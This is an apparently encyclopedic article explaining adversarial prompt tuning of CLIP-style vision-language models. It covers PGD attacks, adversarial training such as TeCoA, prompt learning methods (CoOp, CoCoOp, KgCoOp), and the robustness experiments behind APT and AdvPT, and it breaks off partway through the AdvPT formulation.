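# Adversarial prompt tuning of vision-language models

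## What are CLIP, text prompts and adversarial images?

Adversarial prompt tuning is a family of methods that make vision-language models harder to fool. A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. The methods apply to CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, and to models with the same basic design. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, called prompts, one for each possible answer. An attacker can make CLIP pick the wrong prompt on almost every image by shifting the pixels by a few brightness levels, which is too little for most people to notice. Retraining the network on attacked images recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it requires extra computing and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial prompt tuning adjusts the prompts and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

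### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. The image encoder is either a ResNet, an older convolutional design, or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, B and L stand for base and large, the size of the network, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.

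CLIP was trained to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text combinations. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones, which number more than a billion in a full batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

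A model that can match texts to images can also classify. The user writes one prompt per class, for instance "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the prompt whose vector lies closest in angle to the vector of the image. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, write the probability of class i as

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

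Here f is the vector of the image x, w_i is the vector of the prompt for class i, and K is the number of classes. The formula is a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates close scores. CLIP learned τ during training, and Radford and colleagues limited it so that the similarities were never multiplied by more than 100, because training became unstable beyond that.

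Take a photograph of a cat and three classes, with invented similarities of a realistic size and τ at 0.01, the limit just mentioned.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Divided by τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a car | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

Without the temperature (τ = 1), the three probabilities would be about 34, 33 and 32%, with the cat still slightly ahead. CLIP's confident answers therefore depend on small differences in angle, and an attacker only needs to change those differences.

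The prompt vectors do not depend on the image, so a user can compute them once and store them. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier from the prompts. All prompt tuning relies on the fact that changing the prompts changes this classifier without changing CLIP's own weights.

The wording of a prompt affects CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging the vectors of 80 different prompts added another 3.5 points. One reason is that class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog. Another reason is that the texts in CLIP's training data are mostly whole sentences. Even small edits can have large effects.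 Zhou and colleagues found that inserting "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects. With good prompts, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. Classifying images without such labelled examples is called zero-shot classification. A fixed template like "A photo of a {label}." is called a hand-written prompt, to distinguish it from the learned contexts that Zhou and colleagues used instead.

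### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is an ordinary image plus a small change, called the perturbation, that an attacker has computed to make the model give a wrong answer. The definition needs a limit on the size of the change, because otherwise replacing a cat with a car would count as an attack. The limit is usually on the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

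Image files store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets a value of 100 move anywhere between 96 and 104, while a budget of 1/255 keeps it between 99 and 101. The result must still be a valid image, so even with a budget of 4/255, a value of 2 can fall only to 0. The attacker may change every value in the image, in whichever direction does the most harm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values. Changing one of them this slightly hardly turns the image vector, but coordinated changes to all of them can turn it a long way.

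In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judge adversarial perturbations at 2/255 to be completely imperceptible, but say a user who looks closely could notice one at 4/255. Attacks at 2/255 reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the ViT-L/14 CLIP model they tested from 74.9% to 0.0%. Its average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

In the cat example, suppose the attack lowers the similarity with "cat" from 0.27 to 0.23 and raises the similarity with "dog" from 0.24 to 0.26. The probabilities are then 95.0% for dog and 4.7% for cat.

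The standard way to find the perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack for image classifiers. PGD searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In the cat example above, it is about 0.05 before the attack and about 3.05 after. One run of PGD goes as follows.

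1. Add to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Pass the image through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction, ignoring how large the gradient is.
5. Pull back to the edge any value that has left the budget or the valid range.
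6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

where L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label, S the set of permitted perturbations, and Π the pulling back. Consider again the pixel of value 100, with a budget of four levels and a step of one. If the random start puts it at 101.5 and the gradient points upward each time, it goes to 102.5, then 103.5, and then to 104, because 104.5 is out of bounds.

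The strength of the attack depends on the number and size of its steps. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan et al., 2024), which introduced the prompt-tuning method APT, uses three steps of 2ε/3 in training and 100 steps of ε/4 in testing. The three training steps add up to 2ε, just enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other, so the training attack takes little compute and is fairly crude. The 100 smaller steps in the test attack allow many more corrections.

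PGD uses gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights. With CLIP, the attacker also needs text prompts, because the loss compares the image's vector with the prompts' vectors.

An attack that uses gradients cannot prove that a model is safe, because its search may miss a stronger perturbation. To test this concern, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Their evidence came from small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and they acknowledged that isolated perturbations with higher losses could exist. Researchers now often add AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, as a check. Schlarmann and colleagues used the first two, at 100 iterations each, for the CLIP figures above.

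### Adversarial training, and what the scores measure

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images in place of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues express it as a single problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest for an image x with label y. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data 𝒟. In practice the two alternate. PGD attacks a batch of images, the optimiser changes the weights so that the model does better on them, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the changed model. New perturbations are needed as the weights change because those made against earlier weights may have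 no effect on the current model.

Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step needs a pass through the network and back. With ten steps, each update takes roughly eleven such passes instead of one. Classifying attacked images also requires a larger network than classifying clean ones. Even so, the best network of Mądry and colleagues was only 46% accurate against their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

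A defended model has two main scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly, and robustness is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 images right, and 400 of them right after the attack, has a clean accuracy of 70% and a robustness of 40%. Robustness figures for different attacks or budgets are not comparable, and a high figure may only reflect a weak attack. Raising one score also tends to lower the other, as the history of CLIP's defences shows.

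The third quantity is the number of shots, meaning labelled training images per class. Li and colleagues train with 1, 4 or 16 shots and with the whole training set, except on ImageNet, where they stop at 100 shots because they lacked the computing power for more. With 16 shots, ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 16,000 training images, a little over 1% of the full set. The test set is the same for any number of shots.

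### Two earlier ways of hardening CLIP

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, were the first to ask whether CLIP could become robust on datasets that the defence had never seen. An image classifier normally ends in an output layer with one slot per class, and adversarial training with such a layer yields a model that can name only those classes. Mao and colleagues kept CLIP's prompt vectors in that position. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), attacks ImageNet images with PGD and retrains the image encoder until the attacked images again lie close to the prompt for the right class. The text encoder stays frozen. With φ for the image encoder and n training images, the problem is

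$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,w_{y_i})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,w_k)}}$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with CLIP's softmax as the classifier. It omits the temperature, as Schlarmann and colleagues do. After training, a user can still type prompts for new classes.

Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of more than 31 points over undefended CLIP across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a later paper in the same line, they trained against a light attack of two PGD steps at a budget of 1/255, over ten passes through the data. Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten steps and only two passes. They estimated that two passes take about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally. The ViT-L/14 model was trained on 256 GPUs for 12 days,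 so two passes would take roughly six days on one of those GPUs, for a single encoder trained at a single attack budget.

The larger cost is in clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA encoders at two budgets and tested them on ImageNet and on their 13 other datasets:

| ViT-L/14 image encoder | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other datasets, attacked at 4/255 |
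|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, training budget 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA, training budget 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 31.9 |

Accuracy on ImageNet does not fall, because the encoder has just been trained on its labels. On other datasets the stronger defence lowers accuracy by almost 19 points on average, with much larger drops on some. Accuracy falls from 77.9% to 37.9% on car models and from 62.6% to 22.5% on satellite images. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the losses to the fixed set of ImageNet prompts, because training pulls images towards those 1,000 text vectors and does not account for what happens near any others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, describe the same damage as overfitting and find that adversarial retraining moves the weights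 further from the original CLIP than ordinary retraining does.

Most of the successors to TeCoA try to reduce this loss. Schlarmann and colleagues drop labels and prompts and train the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one. At a training budget of 4/255, this raises average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets from 54.2% to 61.1%, with about the same robustness. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, go back to captioned images from the web, using a million of them instead of ImageNet's labels. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, ran adversarial training from scratch on web-scale data instead of retraining an existing model. They report robustness on ImageNet about 20% above the best earlier models, but few laboratories can afford the method. TeCoA remains the standard baseline,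 and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with TeCoA and six later ones.

Adversarial visual prompting changes a model's input and leaves its weights fixed. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) learn a pattern of pixel values and add it to each image before passing the image to the model. They use gradients, as an attacker would, but adjust the pattern to lower the loss on both clean and attacked images.

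One pattern for all images did not protect the network well. Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, where the undefended network had 94.92% clean accuracy and no robustness. The universal pattern raised robustness to 16.9% against ten-step PGD but cut clean accuracy to 27.75%. Using a separate pattern for each class did even worse when they trained the patterns independently. The correct class of a test image is unknown, so the method has to try every pattern and keep the most confident answer. But the pattern trained for "ship" made images look like ships to the network even when they showed frogs.

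Chen and colleagues then trained the patterns jointly, penalising any pattern that pulled images of other classes towards its own. This version reached 57.57% clean accuracy and 34.75% robustness. It took 1.4 times the normal running time, while three other test-time defences took 59 to 518 times. Two of those three were more robust. The loss of 37 points of clean accuracy is severe, and trying every pattern on every image takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

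None of these numbers come from CLIP. Mao and colleagues tested a learned visual prompt on CLIP and found that it worked better than retraining the encoder when the loss did not use text, but worse when the loss did.

Neither TeCoA nor visual prompting changes the wording of the text prompts. Li and colleagues freeze an image encoder made robust by TeCoA and learn the context around the class name in the prompt.

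## How does CoOp learn a prompt from a few images?

Li and colleagues took their prompt-learning method from CoOp (context optimisation), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021 to replace the search for good wording. Several examples motivated Zhou and colleagues, including the gain of more than 5 points from adding "a" on Caltech101. Adding "flower" helps on a dataset of flowers, and "satellite" helps on satellite images, where putting "centered" before "satellite photo" helps a little more. Finding such wordings takes trial and error on labelled images set aside for testing them, and the result may still not be the best possible prompt. CoOp drops the words around the class name and uses gradient descent to find a replacement.

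The goal of CoOp was ordinary accuracy. Neither these experiments nor the follow-up work below includes an attacker, so every accuracy in this section is a clean accuracy.

### The prompt, the loss and the gradient

CLIP first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. It then looks up each token's word embedding, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the models that Zhou and colleagues describe. The text encoder turns this sequence of up to 77 embeddings into one vector for the whole text.

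A context vector is also a list of 512 numbers, and it enters the text encoder where a word embedding would. It doesn't have to match any entry in the vocabulary. An optimiser can therefore move it by tiny amounts in any direction, whereas nothing lies between the words "photo" and "picture". CoOp's prompt is

$$t=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_M[\text{CLASS}]$$

where each [V] is a context vector, M is the context length, and [CLASS] stands for the ordinary word embeddings of the class name. The class name can also sit in the middle, with half of the vectors on either side, but the two positions gave similar results.

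Let g be the text encoder, t_i the prompt for class i, and f the vector of image x. The probability p_i of class i follows CLIP's usual formula, with g(t_i) in place of the hand-written prompt's vector w_i. The loss L is again the cross-entropy, −log p_y for the correct class y. The context vectors are the only quantities that training may change. For one image, the gradient that tells the optimiser how to change them is

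$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial [V]_m}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=y]}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\partial \cos(g(t_j),f)}{\partial [V]_m}$$

The symbol 𝟙[j = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first factor measures how wrong the model is about class j. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, with probabilities of 95.2, 4.7 and 0.1%, it is about −4.8 percentage points for "cat", 4.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "car". The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it slightly raises the similarity with "cat" and lowers the one with "dog". If the photograph showed a dog, the factors would be about −95 for "dog" and 95 for "cat". Misclassified images therefore change the context vectors much more than correctly classified ones.

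The second factor describes how a small change to a context vector would alter the similarity between the image and class j. Computing it requires backpropagation through every layer of the text encoder. The gradient passes through the encoder's weights, but the optimiser does not update them, so they stay frozen. Backpropagation does not go through the image encoder, because the image's vector does not depend on the prompt.

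Zhou and colleagues credit much of CoOp's success to passing the learned prompt through the text encoder, which lets training use the encoder's existing knowledge of language. They compared CoOp with simpler ways of adjusting the class vectors on ImageNet, using 16 shots and a ResNet-50 image encoder. The hand-written prompt scored 58.18%. Learning a transformation of the text encoder's output gave 58.86%, learning a bias to add to that output gave 60.93%, and CoOp gave 62.95%.

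Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that backpropagation through the network slows training and requires access to the model's weights. They prefer adapters, small trainable modules that usually sit at the end of the network and need gradients only there.

### The training recipe

By default, CoOp learns 16 context vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total. It draws their starting values from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, then trains them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The learning rate stays at 0.00001 for the first epoch, or pass through the training images, because larger steps early on made the gradients explode. It then falls from 0.002 along a cosine curve.

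Training lasts up to 200 epochs with 8 or 16 shots, 100 with 2 or 4, and 50 with a single shot. The limit is always 50 epochs on ImageNet. Classifying an image after training takes no more computation than with hand-written prompts.

With four context vectors, CoOp averaged 72.65% accuracy over the 11 test datasets whether the vectors started from random values or from the embeddings of "a photo of a". Zhou and colleagues recommend the random start because it is simpler.

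Increasing the context from 4 to 8 to 16 vectors raised average accuracy on the datasets that supplied the training images, but shorter contexts generalized better to unusual pictures of the same classes. Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same objects, again with a ResNet-50. The hand-written prompt scored 33.32% on the sketches, while CoOp scored 32.74% with 16 vectors and 34.67% with 4. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness to distribution shift, which is different from robustness to an attack. Even ImageNet-A, which they call adversarially filtered, consists of unaltered photographs that common classifiers get wrong.

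### One context for all classes, or one for each

The prompt above uses a unified context (UC), meaning that all K classes share the same M vectors and only the class name differs:

$$t_i=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_M[\text{CLASS}_i]\qquad\text{for every class } i$$

The alternative is a class-specific context (CSC), in which every class has M vectors of its own:

$$t_i=[V]_1^i[V]_2^i\dots[V]_M^i[\text{CLASS}_i],\qquad [V]_1^i\dots[V]_M^i\neq[V]_1^j\dots[V]_M^j\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

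A unified context of 16 vectors has 8,192 learned numbers regardless of the number of classes. A class-specific context has 8,192 for each class, or 81,920 for a dataset with 10 classes and about 8.2 million for ImageNet.

The two designs also learn differently from each image. Under UC, all K terms of the gradient sum update the same vectors, so every image affects every prompt. Under CSC, the vectors of class i receive only the term for class i, which is close to zero when the model is already confident that an image does not show that class. Each class's context therefore learns mostly from its own few images and from images of other classes that the model confuses with it.

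### Results on 11 datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots, averaging three runs for each setting. Two shots were enough for CoOp to clearly beat hand-written prompts on average, and with 16 shots it led by about 15 points.

The gain varied widely between datasets. It was over 45 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, where 16 shots means 160 training images. It was over 20 points on DTD, a set of textures, and more than 10 on flowers, car models, aircraft models, scenes and human actions. ImageNet gained 4.77 points. CoOp gained little on pet breeds and did worse than the hand-written prompt on Food101, a set of dishes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Food101 result to its training images, some of which have garish colours or wrong labels. With so few images per class, a single wrong label has a large effect on the learned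 prompt.

Part of the 15 points may reflect weak hand-written prompts. The template for EuroSAT, for example, was "a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]." On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues also compared CoOp with a stronger baseline, the average of many prompts that CLIP's developers had tuned for that dataset. With a ResNet-50, this baseline scored 60.41%, which cut CoOp's lead from 4.77 to 2.54 points. With a ViT-B/16, CoOp led it by 3.18 points.

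The other baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) explains that a linear probe learns its class weights from scratch, while CoOp gets them from the text encoder. Learning from scratch is much harder with few images. The probe needed more than four shots on average to match hand-written prompts, and on ImageNet its 55.87% accuracy at 16 shots was still below theirs. It performed about as well as CoOp on DTD, EuroSAT, Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft.

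Much of CoOp's large lead over the original linear probe at one or two shots arises because the probe started from random values. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues instead started the probe from the vectors of CLIP's hand-written prompts, it beat more elaborate adapters unless the experimenter retuned those adapters for each dataset.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained CLIP's image encoder on the 16-shot ImageNet data, and accuracy fell to 18.28%. Results like this persuaded many researchers that retraining the whole model on a few images would not work. But Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, trace such failures to the optimiser. The popular optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. With only a handful of images, these estimates are too small, so the steps are far too large.

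Mrabah and colleagues retrained both encoders of a ViT-B/16 CLIP with plain SGD and raised its average accuracy over the same 11 datasets from 64.1% to 72.8% with one shot and 83.0% with 16. Their method beat CoOp on average at every number of shots and with all three image encoders they tried. The reason to use CoOp is now less its accuracy than that it learns only a few thousand numbers and leaves the original model unchanged.

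### Which context suits which dataset

The unified context did better on average, but the better choice varied by dataset. The following advice from Zhou and colleagues holds most clearly at 16 shots.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Better context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | General objects | 1,000 | Unified |
| Caltech101 | General objects | 100 | Unified |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 397 | Unified |
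| UCF101 | Human actions | 101 | Unified |
| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 37 | Unified |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | Unified |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 196 | Class-specific |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 102 | Class-specific |
| FGVCAircraft | Aircraft models | 100 | Class-specific |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | Class-specific |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 10 | Class-specific |

Class-specific contexts mostly performed worse than the unified context with fewer than 8 training images per class. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to class-specific contexts having more parameters, which need more data.

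Four of the five datasets that favour class-specific contexts are the ones where the linear probe roughly matched CoOp. A class-specific context resembles a linear probe in that each class can be adjusted more or less independently of the others. This independence seems to help when labelled images give the model more information than the class name does, as one might expect for an aircraft's model number. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. The number of classes does not explain which datasets favour class-specific contexts, since both groups include datasets of about 100 classes.

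Later researchers mostly treated UC as the standard version. For example, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021) compared *CLIP-Adapter* with the CoOp variant they chose as best, which uses a shared 16-vector context with the class name at the end. The same choice may not be best for attacked images.

### Overfitting to the training classes

A hand-written prompt works for any class name, and a unified context should too, since a user can put a new name after the learned vectors. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. They split the classes of each of the 11 datasets into two equal halves, base and new. They learned a context from 16 images of each base class, then tested it separately on the base classes and the new classes. They used a ViT-B/16 and four context vectors that started from "a photo of a". They left out class-specific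 contexts because a new class has no vectors of its own.

| Dataset | Base: CLIP | Base: CoOp | Base: CoCoOp | New: CLIP | New: CoOp | New: CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 80.5 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| Flowers102 | 72.1 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 77.8 | 59.7 | 71.8 |
| DTD | 53.2 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 59.9 | 41.2 | 56.0 |
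| FGVCAircraft | 27.2 | 40.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 23.7 |

CoOp scored 13 points higher than CLIP with hand-written prompts on the base classes, but 11 points lower on the new classes, where it fell below CLIP on all 11 datasets. The drop on ImageNet was very small, perhaps because its 500 base classes are varied enough to keep the context general. The comparison is slightly unfair to CoOp, because CLIP's developers had tuned the hand-written prompts using all the classes, including those treated as new here. Even so, a prompt that describes flowers in general should not score 18 points below CLIP on unfamiliar flowers, as CoOp's did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that CoOp overfits the base classes.

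Their remedy, CoCoOp (conditional context optimisation), adjusts the context to each image. A small network h, which they call Meta-Net, takes the image's vector f and produces one vector of 512 numbers, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

$$[V]_m(f)=[V]_m+h_\theta(f),\qquad m=1,\dots,M$$

Training adjusts the network's weights θ and the context vectors together, using the same loss as before. A context that describes individual images should be less likely to specialise in one list of classes.

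CoCoOp recovered most of the loss on new classes but lost about two points on base classes. It still scored lower than the hand-written prompts on new classes in 7 of the 11 datasets. In a test closer to practical use, where the model had to choose among base and new classes together, CoOp averaged 65.55%, only slightly higher than CLIP's 65.22%, while CoCoOp averaged 69.13%.

Extra capacity does not explain CoCoOp's improvement over CoOp. Meta-Net increases the number of learned values from 2,048 to 34,816, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a CoOp with 60 context vectors, or 30,720 values. This larger CoOp scored 65.34% on ImageNet's new classes, below both the smaller CoOp and CoCoOp.

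CoCoOp's drawback is that it is slower than CoOp, because it has to send a fresh set of prompts through the text encoder for every image, whereas CoOp sends its prompts through once for a whole batch. In *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023) measured training times of 6 milliseconds per image for CoOp and 160 for CoCoOp.

They also found a cheaper remedy. Across the 11 datasets, CoOp lost more accuracy on new classes the further its class vectors had moved from those of the hand-written prompts. Their method, KgCoOp, therefore adds a penalty on that distance to CoOp's loss:

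$$L_{\text{KgCoOp}}=L+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\|g(t_i)-w_i\right\|_2^2$$

Here w_i is the vector of the hand-written prompt for class i, and λ = 8 worked best. KgCoOp averaged 80.73% on base classes and 73.6% on new ones, with the same training time as CoOp. In the same experiments, Yao and colleagues measured 67.99% for CoOp on new classes, almost five points more than Zhou and colleagues had reported. CoOp therefore scored about 6 points below hand-written prompts in Yao and colleagues' runs, compared with about 11 in Zhou and colleagues', so it is more certain that CoOp does worse on new classes than how much worse it does.

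## How are context vectors tuned against an attacker?

Adversarial prompt tuning fits context vectors to attacked images, whereas CoOp fits them to clean ones. An attack on CLIP also needs text prompts, which can differ from the prompts that later classify the image. Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack prompts matters, and the results led to their method, APT.

### Attacking with one prompt and classifying with another

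Let t be the prompt that classifies the image and t′ the prompt that the attacker uses. The attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,t',\,y)$$

PGD searches for it by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=y]}{\tau}\,\nabla_x\cos(w'_j,f(x))$$

Here w′_j is the vector of the attack prompt for class j, and f(x) is the vector of the image. The first factor, which also appears in CoOp's gradient, is negative for the correct class and positive for the others. An attacker who climbs the gradient therefore turns the image's vector away from the correct prompt and towards the wrong prompts it already lies close to. Changing the wording of the attack prompts changes the vectors w′_j, and so changes the direction in which the attack turns the image's vector.

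Li and colleagues tried six prompts for both classifying and attacking, which makes 36 combinations. Four were natural wordings, one put random letters before the class name ("nsek ljsd iofw enjk [CLASS]"), and one put random digits there. They used a ViT-B/32 image encoder and 100 steps of PGD, and averaged the robustness over the same 11 datasets as CoOp. Each row below is a prompt for classifying, and each column is a prompt for attacking.

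| Classify with | [CLASS] | a photo of a | an image of a | this is a photo of a | Random letters | Random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLASS] | **9.97** | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| a photo of a | 11.32 | **10.40** | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| an image of a | 11.16 | 10.47 | **10.42** | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
| this is a photo of a | 11.45 | 10.55 | 10.70 | **10.61** | 13.81 | 12.61 |
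| Random letters | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | **8.53** | 9.59 |
| Random digits | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | **9.40** |

Li and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget for this experiment. The 10.40% for "a photo of a" matches their average for a TeCoA encoder at 4/255, so the encoder was almost certainly robust. An undefended CLIP would have scored close to zero everywhere.

In five of the six rows, the attack did the most damage when both prompts were the same. The exception is "this is a photo of a", where attacking with "a photo of a" was stronger by 0.06 points. The formula predicts this pattern because, when t′ equals t, PGD maximises the loss that reflects the model's answer, so a perturbation made for any other prompt can do at most equal harm. PGD is only an approximate search, so an exception this small is possible.

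Keeping a hand-written prompt secret would give little protection. When an attacker guessed the wrong one of the four natural wordings, the attack weakened by less than one point. Only attacks made with random strings were much weaker against natural prompts, by up to 3.3 points.

The bold diagonal shows that the choice of prompt also affects robustness when the attacker knows the prompt. Robustness in these matched cases ranged from 8.53% for random letters to 10.61% for "this is a photo of a". Li and colleagues concluded that a prompt might be trained for robustness, but these results support that idea only weakly. The three natural phrases differ by only 0.21 points, and almost all of the range comes from the random strings. Those strings may also lower clean accuracy, which caps robustness, but the results don't include clean accuracy for the six prompts. The experiment shows that a bad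 prompt reduces robustness, but not that any prompt would do much better than an ordinary phrase.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that attacks depend on the wording. The attack altered images of six kinds of animal to lower their similarity to a single hand-written template, and the similarity fell for every image. When the same images were scored against descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", the similarity fell for only 64.8% of them. It fell for 28.6% with a score that compares parts of the image with such descriptions. Some attacked images matched the richer descriptions better than the clean originals did. The 64.8% result comes from changing the text alone, while the 28.6% result also reflects dividing the image into parts.

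### AdvPT: attack once, then fit the prompt

*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2023) introduced AdvPT four months before APT. AdvPT also trains prompts on attacked images, but its attacks use no prompt. The first of its two stages builds a store of attacked image vectors, called the adversarial embedding bank.

1. Pass each training image through CLIP's frozen image encoder and keep its vector.
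2. Use PGD to find a permitted perturbation that moves the image's vector as far as possible from the clean one.
3. Pass the attacked image through the encoder and store the resulting vector in the bank.

After this, AdvPT no longer needs the image encoder for training. The second stage is CoOp with the bank in place of clean images.

4. Put the context vectors in front of each class name, and pass the prompts through the text encoder.
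5. Draw a batch of attacked vectors from the bank and compare each of them with every prompt's vector.
6. Compute the cross-entropy, backpropagate it through the frozen text encoder, and update the context vectors.
7. Return to step 4.

With φ for the image encoder and V for all the context vectors together, the first stage computes

$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\phi(x_i)\big),\qquad e_i=\phi(x_i+\delta_i)$$

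and the second solves

$$\min_{V}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(e_i,\,g(t_{y_i}))/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(e_i,\,g(t_k))/\tau)}$$

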